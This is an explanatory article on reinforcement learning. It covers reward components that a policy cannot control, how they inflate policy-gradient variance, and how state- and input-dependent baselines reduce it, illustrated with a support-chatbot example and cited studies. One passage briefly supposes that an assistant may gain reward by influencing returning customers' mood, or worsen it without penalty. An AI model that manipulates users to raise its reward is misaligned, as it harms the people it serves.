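# Reward components a policy cannot control and their effect on learning

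## Rewards, policies and what lies outside a policy's control

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. Training then makes the actions that came before high rewards more likely. This works best when the reward reflects what the agent did, but rewards usually depend on other things too. A language model may get a low score on a mathematics problem because the problem was hard. The controller of a phone network may get a low score because a football match filled the area with callers. An uncontrolled component is a part of the reward whose distribution stays the same whatever the agent does. It carries no information about which action was better, but the training method receives only the sum of this component and the part that does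 carry that information.

In a hypothetical example, a software company's support chatbot sends each customer one reply, which is worth 1 if it solves the problem and 0 if it does not. The customer then gives a score equal to that value plus 3 if they arrived gloomy or 7 if they arrived cheerful. The two moods are equally likely, and the reply does not affect them. The company wants the chatbot to learn from the 0 or 1, but the training method receives only the total. As a result, a useless reply to a cheerful customer scores higher (7) than a useful reply to a gloomy one (4).

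### The basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field (Murphy, 2024), describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, written θ. The input is whatever the environment supplies and the policy does not choose. For the support assistant, the input is the customer, with a question and a mood, and the action is the reply.

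One run from start to finish is an episode. The assistant's episodes last a single step, but a game or a long conversation has many steps, each with its own reward. The return adds these rewards up, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Discounting favours policies that earn rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

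Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, the same state can lead to different returns. The value function V(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows its policy. A companion quantity, Q(s, a), is the average return when the agent first takes action a and follows its policy from then on. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action with a positive advantage does better than the policy's average in the same situation. A helpful reply from the assistant to a gloomy customer scores only 4, but it has a positive advantage because the assistant's replies to gloomy customers score less than that on average.

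The agent does not know Q or V in advance and has to learn from samples. Policy gradient methods do this by estimating the direction in which a small change of θ would raise the expected return. For a one-step task the expected return in state s is the sum over actions of π(a | s) Q(s, a). Only π depends on θ, so the gradient (the vector of derivatives with respect to θ) is the sum of ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a). By the chain rule, ∇π equals π ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over the actions that the policy itself takes:

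∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) ]

Here J is the expected return and E denotes an average. The agent can estimate this average without knowing Q by taking an action, observing the return and using it in place of Q.

REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest algorithm of this kind, does exactly that after every episode:

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇log π(a | s)

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suspects that the name REINFORCE is a backronym, but it does list the parts of the formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor α is the step size. The eligibility, ∇log π(a | s), is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The offset reinforcement, G − b, determines how far to move in that direction and whether to move forwards or backwards. Here b is the baseline, which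 the algorithm subtracts from the return G. Every score in the support example is positive, so with b = 0 each reply that the assistant tries becomes more likely, even if it is useless. Useful replies can become more likely than useless ones only if updates increase their probability more on average. When b equals V(s), G − b is an estimate of the advantage.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline depends only on the state and not on the action, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). The same text explains that REINFORCE's estimates are right on average but vary so widely between episodes that learning can take a very large number of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of policy gradients, which are easy to write down but hard to estimate precisely.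 Some of the variation comes from the policy's own random choices, and the rest comes from sources outside the policy.

### A cellular network

*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) shows how much of a reward can lie outside a policy's control. It uses five days of hourly data from a mobile phone network of 105 cells, each the area that one antenna serves. Every hour, the policy sets a threshold on signal power that determines when a user can switch to a frequency band with a stronger signal. The reward is minus the percentage of users who had low bandwidth in that hour. The policy observes five features of the network, including the number of active users and channel quality. The researchers trained on a simulator they built by stitching together segments of the recorded history.

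Customers affect the reward more than the threshold does. Their number, location and behaviour shift with news, special events and traffic accidents, and the weather changes how much data each channel can carry. If the policy switches to a better threshold an hour before a concert ends, the reward still falls. Dietterich and colleagues explain that a learner needs many trials to average out this variation before it can detect the effect of an action, and that a policy gradient method needs either a very large number of trials per step or very small steps.

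In the slides for the same work, Dietterich and colleagues use a more familiar example, a car that learns the quickest route to the office. They write that "your actions only control part of the cost", and other drivers determine most of it.

### Exogenous variables

Correlation with the agent's actions is not a reliable test of whether the agent controls a variable. Suppose the assistant apologises at length only to customers who arrive angry. Apologies and anger will be strongly correlated in its records, although no apology caused the anger. Now suppose it greets everyone with the same sentence. Because the greeting never varies, it will not be correlated with mood later in the conversation, but a rude greeting might well have spoiled that mood.

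For this reason Trimponias and Dietterich (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*, define exogeneity by intervention. They use the do-notation of causal inference, in which do(action = a) means that someone sets the action to a, whatever the policy would have chosen. A variable is causally exogenous if setting the action this way leaves the distribution of the variable's future values unchanged, for every action and at every step. All other variables are endogenous, meaning the agent's actions may affect them. The mood on arrival is causally exogenous, because forcing the assistant to send one reply or the other does not change how the customer felt beforehand.

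In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows leads from the action to a later value of the variable, the variable is "action-disconnected" and therefore exogenous. In unusual cases, a variable can be exogenous without being action-disconnected. For example, an action might raise the variable by one route and lower it equally by another, leaving its distribution unchanged.

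Trimponias and Dietterich set a second notion beside the causal one. They first called it statistical exogeneity, and in a revision of January 2026 they renamed it probabilistic exogeneity. It concerns prediction alone. Once the current value of the variable is known, neither the action nor the rest of the state helps to predict its next value. The 2018 paper had already written this as a factorisation. With x for the exogenous part of the state, e for the rest, and a prime for the next step, it reads

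P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) P(e′ | e, x, a)

This pattern is useful in practice because a program can look for it in recorded data without a causal graph. However, the records must contain enough variety. In the records of the assistant with one greeting, mood would look exogenous because there would be no other greeting to compare.

An exogenous variable is not yet an uncontrolled component of the reward. For that, the reward has to contain a term that depends on exogenous variables only:

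r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a)

In the support example, x is the mood, r_exo is the 3 or the 7, and r_end is the 0 or the 1. When a reward has this form, a theorem allows the decision problem to be split in two, and the agent has to solve only one part. Because r_end also depends on x, an exogenous variable may still affect what the agent should do.

Papers define "exogenous" differently. Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, use it only for factors that are independent of the agent's actions and irrelevant to the reward, such as birds flying over a forest trail while a hiker looks for the way. Such factors make the state larger and harder to learn from, but they don't affect the reward. Customer demand and moods do affect the reward, so they are exogenous only in the wider sense used by Trimponias and Dietterich.

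### Four ways in which outside factors enter the reward

The remedy for an outside factor depends on when it takes its value and on whether it interacts with the action.

Prompt difficulty is the standard example of a term fixed before the action. When a language model receives a hard problem, every answer it might give starts from the same low expected reward, just as every reply to a gloomy customer starts from 3. Because the term is fixed before the model answers and is the same for every answer, a trainer can in principle estimate it from the input and subtract it.

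Luck is harder to remove from the return when it occurs after the action. The customer may hear good news between reading the reply and filling in the score, or an accident may close a motorway ten minutes after the network policy has set its threshold. Such events can't be foreseen from the state at the time of the decision. A baseline computed from that state can subtract the average effect of luck, but the deviation from the average stays in the return. Removing that deviation requires information from after the action, which may itself be affected by what the agent did.

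Some inputs that a policy cannot control still change which action is best. Murphy describes the simplest family of such problems, contextual bandits, in which the agent's actions determine the reward but have no effect on the next input. An advertising system does not choose the web page a user is reading, and a doctor in a clinical trial does not choose the patient, but the right advertisement depends on the page and the right treatment depends on the patient. Similarly, suppose the support assistant can offer either a refund or a set of instructions. Angry customers value the refund at 1 and the instructions at 0, and curious customers value them the other way round. If the two moods are equally common, a policy that ignores mood earns 1/2 on average, while one that matches the reply to the mood earns 1. Mood is exogenous here, but a trainer cannot remove its effect by subtracting a fixed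 number for each mood from the reward, because the gap between the two replies, which the assistant has to learn, stays the same.

Real problems often mix additive and interacting effects. In a toy version of the commuting problem by Dietterich and colleagues, traffic adds the same amount to the reward on every road, so it never affects the choice of route. Real traffic jams block particular roads, so they can affect that choice. Demand in the phone network probably has both effects, since it lowers the score at every threshold and may also change which threshold is best. Trimponias and Dietterich say it is unclear how often rewards in practice contain a purely additive exogenous part.

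Finally, a term can look fixed even though the policy has some influence on it. The policy cannot affect the mood in which a customer first writes, but if the customer comes back, a dismissive reply on Monday may worsen their mood on Thursday. This influence runs only between conversations, so it doesn't show when each one is examined alone. Trimponias and Dietterich discuss such indirect paths, in which an action changes one variable and that variable later changes another. A test that checks only whether the action predicts the next value will miss them. The faster of the two search algorithms in the 2018 paper begins with such a test, so it checks every candidate a second time against the endogenous part of the state as well.

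More data does not always show whether a factor is outside the policy's control. Efroni and colleagues point out that certifying a factor as exogenous can be statistically intractable when the action's effect on it is small. An action may also have a large effect, but only in a rare state that the agent reaches by deliberate planning, so records of ordinary behaviour never show it. A mistake here does more harm than adding noise. If the company subtracts the mood of returning customers as though it were chance, an assistant that gradually worsens that mood will get the same adjusted score as one that treats customers well. If the company leaves the mood in, the assistant may gain by influencing it. Researchers study this possibility with causal influence diagrams.

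## What an uncontrolled component does to the gradient

In the support example, the mood can move the rating by 4 points and the reply can move it by only 1, yet the mood has no effect on the average update of a plain policy gradient method. It does change each individual update, so training needs more samples, smaller steps or both.

### Why the component cancels on average

Write the return as G = R + C, where C is the uncontrolled component and R is everything else. REINFORCE multiplies the return by the eligibility, ∇log π(a | s), which statisticians call the score, a name that has nothing to do with the customer's rating. The update then splits into two parts:

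G ∇log π(a | s) = R ∇log π(a | s) + C ∇log π(a | s)

To see that the part containing C averages to zero, fix what the policy observes, s, and suppose that C is independent of the action given s. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

E[ C ∇log π(a | s) | s ] = E[ C | s ] · E[ ∇log π(a | s) | s ]

The average score is a sum over actions, with each action weighted by its probability:

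Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality follows from the chain rule. The sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can make one action more likely only by making others less likely. The product is therefore zero for every s, whatever the average of C, and it stays zero after averaging over s. Subtracting a baseline is the same as adding an uncontrolled component with a minus sign, so it also leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

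The argument extends to tasks with many steps. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, study systems where an outside random process, such as jobs arriving at a server, affects both states and rewards. They prove that, given the agent's current observation, the entire future sequence of inputs from this process is independent of the current action. Any function of the observation and that sequence therefore adds zero to the expected gradient.

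The component has to be independent of the policy's action only given what the policy observes. An assistant that apologises only to angry customers meets this condition, because among customers with the same observed mood, mood does not vary with the reply. The condition fails for Thursday's mood if Monday's reply helped cause it. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an error in the reward depends on the state and action, the expected update gains an extra term, the gradient of the expected total error. Averaging over more episodes does not shrink that term.

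The proof also assumes that the current policy samples the actions and that the update is linear in the return. Clipping the update or dividing by a standard deviation can prevent the cancellation, and uncontrolled reward can then change the policy that training produces.

### The variance that remains

Suppose the assistant's policy has a single parameter θ and sends the useful reply with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, p is 0.5, and the score is +0.5 for the useful reply and −0.5 for the useless one. The expected rating is 5 + p, so the true gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The table gives the update, (G − b) times the score, for the four equally likely combinations of mood and reply. The baseline that depends on the mood is 3.5 for gloomy customers and 7.5 for cheerful ones.

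| Customer | Reply | Rating | No baseline | Baseline of 5.5 | Baseline that knows the mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Useful | 8 | +4.00 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| Gloomy | Useless | 3 | −1.50 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| Gloomy | Useful | 4 | +2.00 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Cheerful | Useless | 7 | −3.50 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| **Average** | | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Variance** | | | 8.56 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Samples for a standard error of 0.025** | | | about 13,700 | 1,600 | 1 |

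All three methods give the correct gradient on average. The last row is the variance divided by 0.025², which is the number of customers the company needs to estimate the gradient to within a tenth of its size.

Most of the variance in the column without a baseline comes from the average rating of 5.5, which is the same for everyone. A constant adds noise too, because it multiplies a score that is sometimes +0.5 and sometimes −0.5. Subtracting 5.5 removes this noise and leaves only the mood's deviation from its average, which is +2 or −2. Each update is then 0.25 plus that deviation times the score, and the variance is

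Var(C) · E[score²] = 4 × 0.25 = 1

If the gap between the two moods doubled from 4 points to 8, the variance would rise to 4, and the company would need 6,400 customers to learn the same thing about its replies.

The zero in the last column is specific to p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, with a baseline that accounts for the mood, the update is 0.01 after a useful reply and 0.81 after a useless one. This variation comes from the policy's random choice of reply and would remain even if every customer arrived in the same mood.

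### Spurious credit in single updates

With the baseline of 5.5, the four equally likely updates are +1.25, +1.25, −0.75 and −0.75. The two negative updates are in the wrong direction, because lowering θ makes the useless reply more likely. One follows a useful reply to a gloomy customer, whose rating of 4 is below the baseline, and the other follows a useless reply to a cheerful customer, whose rating of 7 is above it. Both errors come from spurious credit, the reinforcement that an action receives for reward it did not cause. Spurious credit also makes the two positive updates five times too large. For example, most of the penalty for a useless reply to a gloomy customer comes from the customer's mood.

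If the moods differ by more than 1 point, the value of a useful reply, half of the updates point the wrong way. With a smaller gap, none do. Averaging helps, but slowly at first. The mean of ten updates still points the wrong way 17% of the time, and the mean of a hundred 0.6% of the time.

In a load-balancing experiment by Mao and colleagues, an agent sees the lengths of two queues and sends each new job to one of two equally fast servers. The best policy is to pick the shorter queue, but the return also depends on jobs that arrive after the choice, which the agent cannot control. If a burst of large jobs follows a good choice, both queues grow and the return falls below the average for that state, while a quiet spell can make a bad choice look good. A standard policy gradient method with a state-dependent baseline struggled to learn the shortest-queue rule. A baseline that also depended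 on the arrivals reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50.

### Measuring the input's share

A trainer can estimate how much of the variation in returns comes from the input before deciding whether to do anything about it. By the law of total variance, with x for the input,

Var(G) = E[ Var(G | x) ] + Var( E[G | x] )

The average variance within an input, E[Var(G | x)], can be estimated by running the policy several times on each of many sampled inputs, with freshly sampled actions each time, and averaging the variance of the returns for each input. The variance of the mean returns across inputs estimates Var(E[G | x]), but this estimate is slightly too high because a mean over K runs still varies with the sampled actions. Subtracting the average within-input variance divided by K corrects for this. In the support example, the replies contribute 0.25 to the variance in ratings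 and the moods contribute 4, so mood accounts for 94% of the variance.

Dietterich and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to show that Var(G)/(δε²) trials, where Var(G) is the variance of the return, are enough to estimate a policy's expected return to within ε with a failure probability of at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 8,500 customers when the rating includes mood and 500 when it doesn't.

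"Holding the input fixed" has to mean fixing everything outside the policy's control, including what happens after the action. If a network operator replays the weather but not the traffic, it will count the effect of traffic as an effect of actions. Simulators and recorded traces make a full replay possible. A company can't put a real customer back into the same mood, but it can group customers by a proxy for mood, such as the wording of their first message. The variance between groups gives a lower bound on the mood's contribution.

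Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, applies the law one step at a time and splits the variance of the return into an environmental part and a policy part. When a language model reasons in text alone, each token leads to one next state, so the environmental part is zero once the prompt is fixed. For agents that use tools, both parts are present. Separating them requires repeated runs from the same state and action, and Li treats how many runs this takes as an open problem. Li also argues against suppressing variance indiscriminately, because the policy part is large exactly where the choice of action matters.

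#### Return variance and gradient variance

The input's share of return variance differs from its share of gradient variance, and the two can point in opposite directions. *VI-CuRL* (2026) and Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, both apply the law of total variance to the gradient of a language model, conditioning on the prompt. For a batch of B responses with m responses per prompt, the variance that Choi and colleagues derive is

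(within-prompt variance + m × between-prompt variance) / B

The formula was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a separately computed baseline for each prompt. Sampling eight responses per prompt gave a noisier gradient than sampling one response for each of eight times as many prompts, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

In the support example with the baseline of 5.5, however, this split gives a between-input variance of zero. Cheerful and gloomy customers both produce updates of +1.25 and −0.75, which average 0.25. All of the variance appears within the moods, even though the mood caused it, because within each mood a fixed offset multiplies a score that varies. To measure how much gradient noise an input causes, a trainer should instead compare the gradient's variance before and after subtracting the mean return for that input. In the example,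 this subtraction reduces the variance from 1 to 0.

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker et al., 2018) makes a similar comparison for a baseline that depends on the state. It divides the gradient's variance among the state, the action and the rest of the trajectory. In a task where the policy steers a point mass in two dimensions, the action's part was by far the largest without a baseline, but subtracting the exact value of the state made it much smaller than the trajectory's part. With discounted returns, the trajectory's part also dominated in Humanoid, a simulated walking body. The trajectory's part includes both chance in the environment and the policy's own later actions, so it does not isolate uncontrolled reward. The learned baselines used in practice left far more variance than exact ones.

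### Signal-to-noise results for REINFORCE

Whether a given variance is a problem depends on the size of the gradient. Roberts and Tedrake (2008), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that the ratio of signal to noise predicts long-term learning performance well. More recent work often uses the inverse, the noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = Var(estimate) / ‖∇J‖²

The ratio equals the number of samples at which the standard error of the average update is as large as the gradient. In the support example, it is 137 without a baseline, 16 with the constant baseline and 0 with the baseline that depends on the mood.

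*Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) calculates this ratio exactly for a family of control problems in which the action is a linear function of the state plus random exploration noise with variance σ². The starting state is random with variance σ₀². When σ₀² is much larger than σ², the ratio in a one-step problem grows in proportion to σ₀²/σ².

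The proof splits the return into three parts: one that depends only on the starting state, one that depends only on the exploration noise, and one that depends on both. Only the part that depends on both contributes to the expected gradient of the controller's coefficients. The starting-state part contributes zero on average but adds variance that grows as σ₀⁶/σ², which dominates when exploration is small. A different controller would change this part, so it is not strictly an uncontrolled component. But it is independent of the exploration noise given the starting state, which is all the zero-mean proof requires.

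Han and Yang also find that the ratio usually rises as training approaches the best policy. In their linear problems with a cost on actions, the best policy uses no exploration noise, so σ shrinks towards zero and the ratio grows without limit. On a simulated mass pushed along a line, gradient descent with exact gradients converged smoothly, while stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which used sampled gradients, began to oscillate near the optimum. In a nonlinear system with small batches and large steps, a single inaccurate update near the optimum made the policy collapse. The ratio also rose during training in two control tasks with neural network policies.

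The support example is similar. With the average rating subtracted, the mood's contribution to the ratio is 4/(p(1 − p)), which is 16 at p = 0.5 and about 400 at p = 0.99. As the assistant improves, both the gradient and the noise shrink, but the squared gradient shrinks faster. Mood swings that were a minor problem early in training can therefore hide the remaining signal later.

These results are for REINFORCE without a baseline. A baseline that depends on the starting state would remove much of the noise in the one-step problem, but Han and Yang leave that case to future work. They cite an earlier result on bandits showing that the variance near the optimal policy can be unbounded with any baseline.

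### The cost in step size and training time

A noisy gradient forces a trainer to take smaller steps. *h1* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason over longer horizons, gives a standard bound on the expected improvement from one update with step size η:

improvement ≥ η ‖∇J‖² (1 − (Lη/2)(1 + NSR))

Here L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters change. The guaranteed improvement is largest at η = 1/(L(1 + NSR)), where it equals ‖∇J‖²/(2L(1 + NSR)). With one customer per update, the best step size and the guaranteed improvement are both 17 times smaller than without noise if the baseline is constant, and 138 times smaller if there is no baseline. Real training can do better than this worst-case bound, but the bound shows why noise slows learning even though it cancels on average.

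The alternative is to average over a larger batch, which divides the ratio by the batch size. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes the limits of this. While noise dominates, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates. Once the noise is small compared with the gradient, larger batches mostly waste computation. The paper's formula for the number of updates needed to reach a target is

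K = K_min (1 + B_crit/B)

where B is the batch size, K_min is the number of updates needed with an unlimited batch, and B_crit, the critical batch size, is the point at which training takes twice that number. Multiplying by B gives the total number of samples, K_min (B + B_crit). If outside factors raise the critical batch size tenfold, a trainer who uses small batches needs about ten times as many samples.

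In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a noisy update follows the true gradient. They used the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 when both point the same way. For an unbiased estimator, the expected cosine is approximately 1/√(1 + NSR/B), where NSR is the noise-to-signal ratio and B is the number of episodes per update. They tested GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average over several attempts from the same starting point, on two simulated control tasks. As episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 steps, the noise-to-signal ratio rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, a running robot. By their formula, an unbiased method would need about 600 episodes per update to reach a cosine of 0.9 in HalfCheetah with 5-step episodes, and about 17,000 with 200-step episodes.

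This is partly because each episode ended in a single reward, and the update multiplies that reward by the sum of the scores of all the actions. An uncontrolled component of the reward therefore multiplies the score of every action in the episode. The measured ratios also include the randomness of the policy's own actions, so they do not isolate the effect of uncontrolled reward.

The gradient is also mostly noise in language model training at common batch sizes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts per update, the length of the measured gradient fell almost as fast as one over the square root of the batch size, which is the rate expected when the gradient is mostly noise. The decline slowed only at the largest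 batches, up to 4,096 prompts.

In the same experiments, a larger batch helped only when the learning rate also increased. When the team doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more samples to reach the target. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size kept the number of samples roughly constant, and because hardware generates text more efficiently in large batches, training time fell by up to 29%. *Two Clocks* (2026) adds that the critical batch size falls as the learning rate grows, so a trainer cannot determine it from the noise alone.

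When rewards come from paid annotators, a trainer can spend money on more accurate ratings or on more episodes. Timor and colleagues compare the two for noise that is independent across steps and averages zero. They bound the variance that this noise adds to REINFORCE, and the bound is proportional to the noise's variance divided by the number of episodes. If accuracy improves quickly with price, buying the most accurate ratings minimizes the bound. If some noise remains at any price, buying the cheapest ratings and as many episodes as the budget allows minimizes it. A customer's mood is closer to the second case, since some customers would still arrive gloomy however careful the questionnaire.

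## Baselines that take the input into account

A baseline that depends only on the current state cannot remove the effect of inputs that arrive after the action, and in many tasks those inputs cause most of the uncontrolled reward. But a trainer usually computes updates after the episode ends, when those inputs have already been recorded.

### The load-balancing problem

In 2018, Mao and colleagues introduced baselines that use later inputs. Their motivating example was the two-server load-balancing task from the previous section. Jobs arrive at random moments, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, so most are small and a few are very large. After each choice of server, the reward is minus the number of jobs in the queues multiplied by the time since the last choice. The return is therefore low when many jobs wait for a long time.

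Suppose the average return from the current queue lengths is −100 (the numbers here are invented). The return is about −40 if the next jobs are small and about −160 if several are large. Picking the shorter queue instead of the longer one raises the return by 2, and the agent currently picks each equally often. With a baseline of −100, either choice gets a credit of roughly +60 or −60, depending on which jobs arrive afterward. A better estimate of the state's value would not help, because −100 is already exact. If the baseline is instead the average return for the jobs that did arrive, −40 or −160, the credit is +1 for the shorter queue and −1 for the longer one.

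The agent could not use such a baseline to choose a server, because that would require knowing the future, but only the training procedure needs the baseline. In a simulator, the trainer can generate the whole sequence of jobs in advance. In a real system, the trainer can record the jobs as they arrive and compute the baselines afterwards.

### Input-driven decision processes

The formal model is a Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, with an added input process. Its parts are

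next state: P(s′ | s, a, x)

next input: P(x′ | x and all earlier inputs)

reward: r(s, a, x)

Inputs affect states and rewards, but states and actions do not influence the next input. The policy may observe the current input, as a walking robot with a wind sensor does, if the next input depends only on the current one. If the policy observes only the state, the inputs can follow any pattern over time.

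A baseline b(o, X) can depend on both what the policy observes, o, and the whole sequence of inputs from the current step onwards, X. Such a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, by the theorem of Mao and colleagues from the previous section.

Among all such baselines, the one that minimises the variance of the gradient is

b*(o, X) = E[ ‖∇log π(a | o)‖² Q(o, a, X) ] / E[ ‖∇log π(a | o)‖² ]

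Both averages are over the policy's actions, and Q(o, a, X) is the expected return after action a when the inputs are X. The formula follows because the variance is quadratic in b, with a single minimum. The formula is a weighted average of returns that gives more weight to actions with a large score (the eligibility).

The weights matter when the policy strongly prefers one action. Suppose the support assistant sends the useful reply with probability 0.9. Gloomy customers then give an average rating of 3.9, and using that average as the baseline gives an update of 0.01 after the useful reply and 0.81 after the other. The optimal baseline for these customers is 3.1, which gives an update of 0.09 after either reply and so removes the variance. In larger problems, a baseline can rarely remove all the variance, and the optimal baseline is harder to estimate than the average. Mao and colleagues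 therefore use the average, V(o, X), which is the expected return given the observation and the input sequence.

They also work out a small case by hand. A walker on a line chooses a step of +1 or −1, a random disturbance moves it by another +1 or −1, and its reward is the total distance it moves forward. At the start of training it chooses each step equally often, so the value of every state is zero and a state-dependent baseline removes nothing. With a discount factor γ, subtracting the effect of the disturbances lowers the variance of the gradient by

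Var(a) Var(x) / (4(1 − γ²)²)

At γ = 0.99, a baseline that depends on the input halves the variance. If each disturbance were ten times as large, the baseline would reduce the variance by a factor of about 100. Since the disturbances can be of any size, a baseline that depends only on the state can be arbitrarily worse.

### Learning a baseline for each input sequence

V(o, X) is hard to learn because the sequence X may contain hundreds of values. Mao and colleagues tried feeding the sequence to a recurrent network, but this gave no significant gain over the standard baseline on load balancing or on a walking robot. The two methods that worked both rely on replaying the same inputs several times while the policy acts differently each time.

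One method fixes a small number of input sequences, ten in the experiments, and trains a single policy on all of them, with a separate value network for each sequence. For every batch of episodes, the trainer picks one sequence at random, runs the policy on it, and uses that sequence's network to compute the baseline. It then trains the network on the new returns. The method is simple, but ten sequences may be too few for the policy to perform well on new ones.

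The other method uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new case from a few examples. The trainer generates a new input sequence and runs the policy on it several times. It uses half of the runs to adapt a shared value network to this sequence, then uses the adapted network to compute baselines for the other half. The two halves then swap roles. The trainer then updates the shared network to adapt better next time.

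The split between halves prevents bias. A network that has just learned from a run partly reproduces that run's return, which depends on the actions taken, so its output would not be a valid baseline for that run.

### Results on servers, robots and video

With two servers, the 50-fold reduction in gradient variance came with a 33% higher reward in testing. Only the agent trained with the input-dependent baseline came close to the best policy.

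Mao and colleagues then tried a harder version with ten servers of different speeds, where no formula for the best policy is known. They also trained a video player to choose among seven quality levels while the bandwidth of a mobile connection changed. Its reward combined picture resolution, pauses in playback and the number of quality changes. In both tasks, the agents with input-dependent baselines did better than the best hand-written rule, which did better than the agent with a standard baseline. Input-dependent baselines gave 25–33% higher test reward than the standard baseline.

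The robot experiments used three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker in random wind, a half-cheetah running over floating tiles, and a seven-jointed arm following a target that moved at random. With TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, the new baseline made test rewards 1.25 to 3 times as high. With PPO, a popular successor, it made them 1.42 to 3.5 times as high. The walker learned to lean into a headwind and put its leg forward quickly. When the researchers hid the wind from the walker, its performance fell slightly, but the new baseline still helped.

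Each test used 100 input sequences absent from training, so memorised sequences cannot explain the gains. The meta-learned baseline eventually gave the best results in all these tasks, probably because its policy trained on many more sequences. However, Mao and colleagues chose or modified each task so that random inputs would matter. They left out Atari games, a common benchmark, because those games have no comparable outside input. The results therefore show how much the method helps when inputs cause much of the variance, but give little evidence of how often that happens.

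Both ways of learning the baseline also need inputs that can be repeated, so they cannot be used when the inputs come from real customers. Mao and colleagues leave open how best to learn these baselines in such settings.

### What a baseline may depend on

The theorem about input sequences is a case of a broader rule that a baseline may use any information the action did not affect or, more exactly, any information independent of the action given what the policy observed. Once the observation is fixed, only the policy's random draw determines the action, so other information can be related to the action only if it reflects that draw. The information may come from before or after the action.

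*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the same condition for language models and notes that a baseline may even be random. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) lists several kinds of information that trainers have used in baselines under this condition. When a robot learns from camera images, the baseline can use the simulator's exact state. In the game StarCraft II, it can use what the opponent sees. When several agents act at once, the baseline for one can use the others' actions.

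Breaking the rule can do more than weaken the learning signal. Suppose the support company does not record moods, but notices that some customers send a thank-you note after the reply. It splits customers into those who sent a note and those who didn't, and uses each group's average rating as its baseline. Cheerful customers always send a note, while gloomy ones do so only after a useful reply. The table shows the updates when the assistant sends both replies equally often.

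| Customer | Reply | Note | Rating | Baseline | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Useful | Yes | 8 | 6.33 | +0.83 |
| Cheerful | Useless | Yes | 7 | 6.33 | −0.33 |
| Gloomy | Useful | Yes | 4 | 6.33 | −1.17 |
| Gloomy | Useless | No | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | | | −0.17 |

The true gradient is +0.25, but the average update is −0.17, so training makes useful replies less likely. Every gloomy customer who sends a note has received a useful reply. Among customers who send notes, useful replies are therefore linked to gloomy customers, and the average rating for useful replies is below the group's average. If the assistant sends the useful reply with probability p, the average update is −p(1 − p)/(1 + p). This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so training would continue until the assistant sent only useless replies.

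These updates have a variance of 0.51, about half the variance with the constant baseline of 5.5. The new baseline would look like an improvement to someone who measured only the variance.

Some violations are harmless. In language model training, a common baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. This average depends on the response being judged because it includes that response's reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* shows that, compared with averaging only the other responses, including it just multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses. With four responses, every update is three quarters of its proper size, and a higher learning rate makes up for that. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) also treats the bias of group averages as negligible, but its own baseline for each token (a word or piece of a word)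 depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens.

Adding information to a baseline is not always worth the extra complexity, even when the rule allows it. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) reviews increasingly elaborate baselines, some of which depend on the action and need a correction to avoid bias. It cites Tucker and colleagues' finding that simple state-dependent baselines can match or beat these when the value function is accurate. Input-dependent baselines can still help, because even a perfect state-dependent baseline cannot remove the effect of future inputs.

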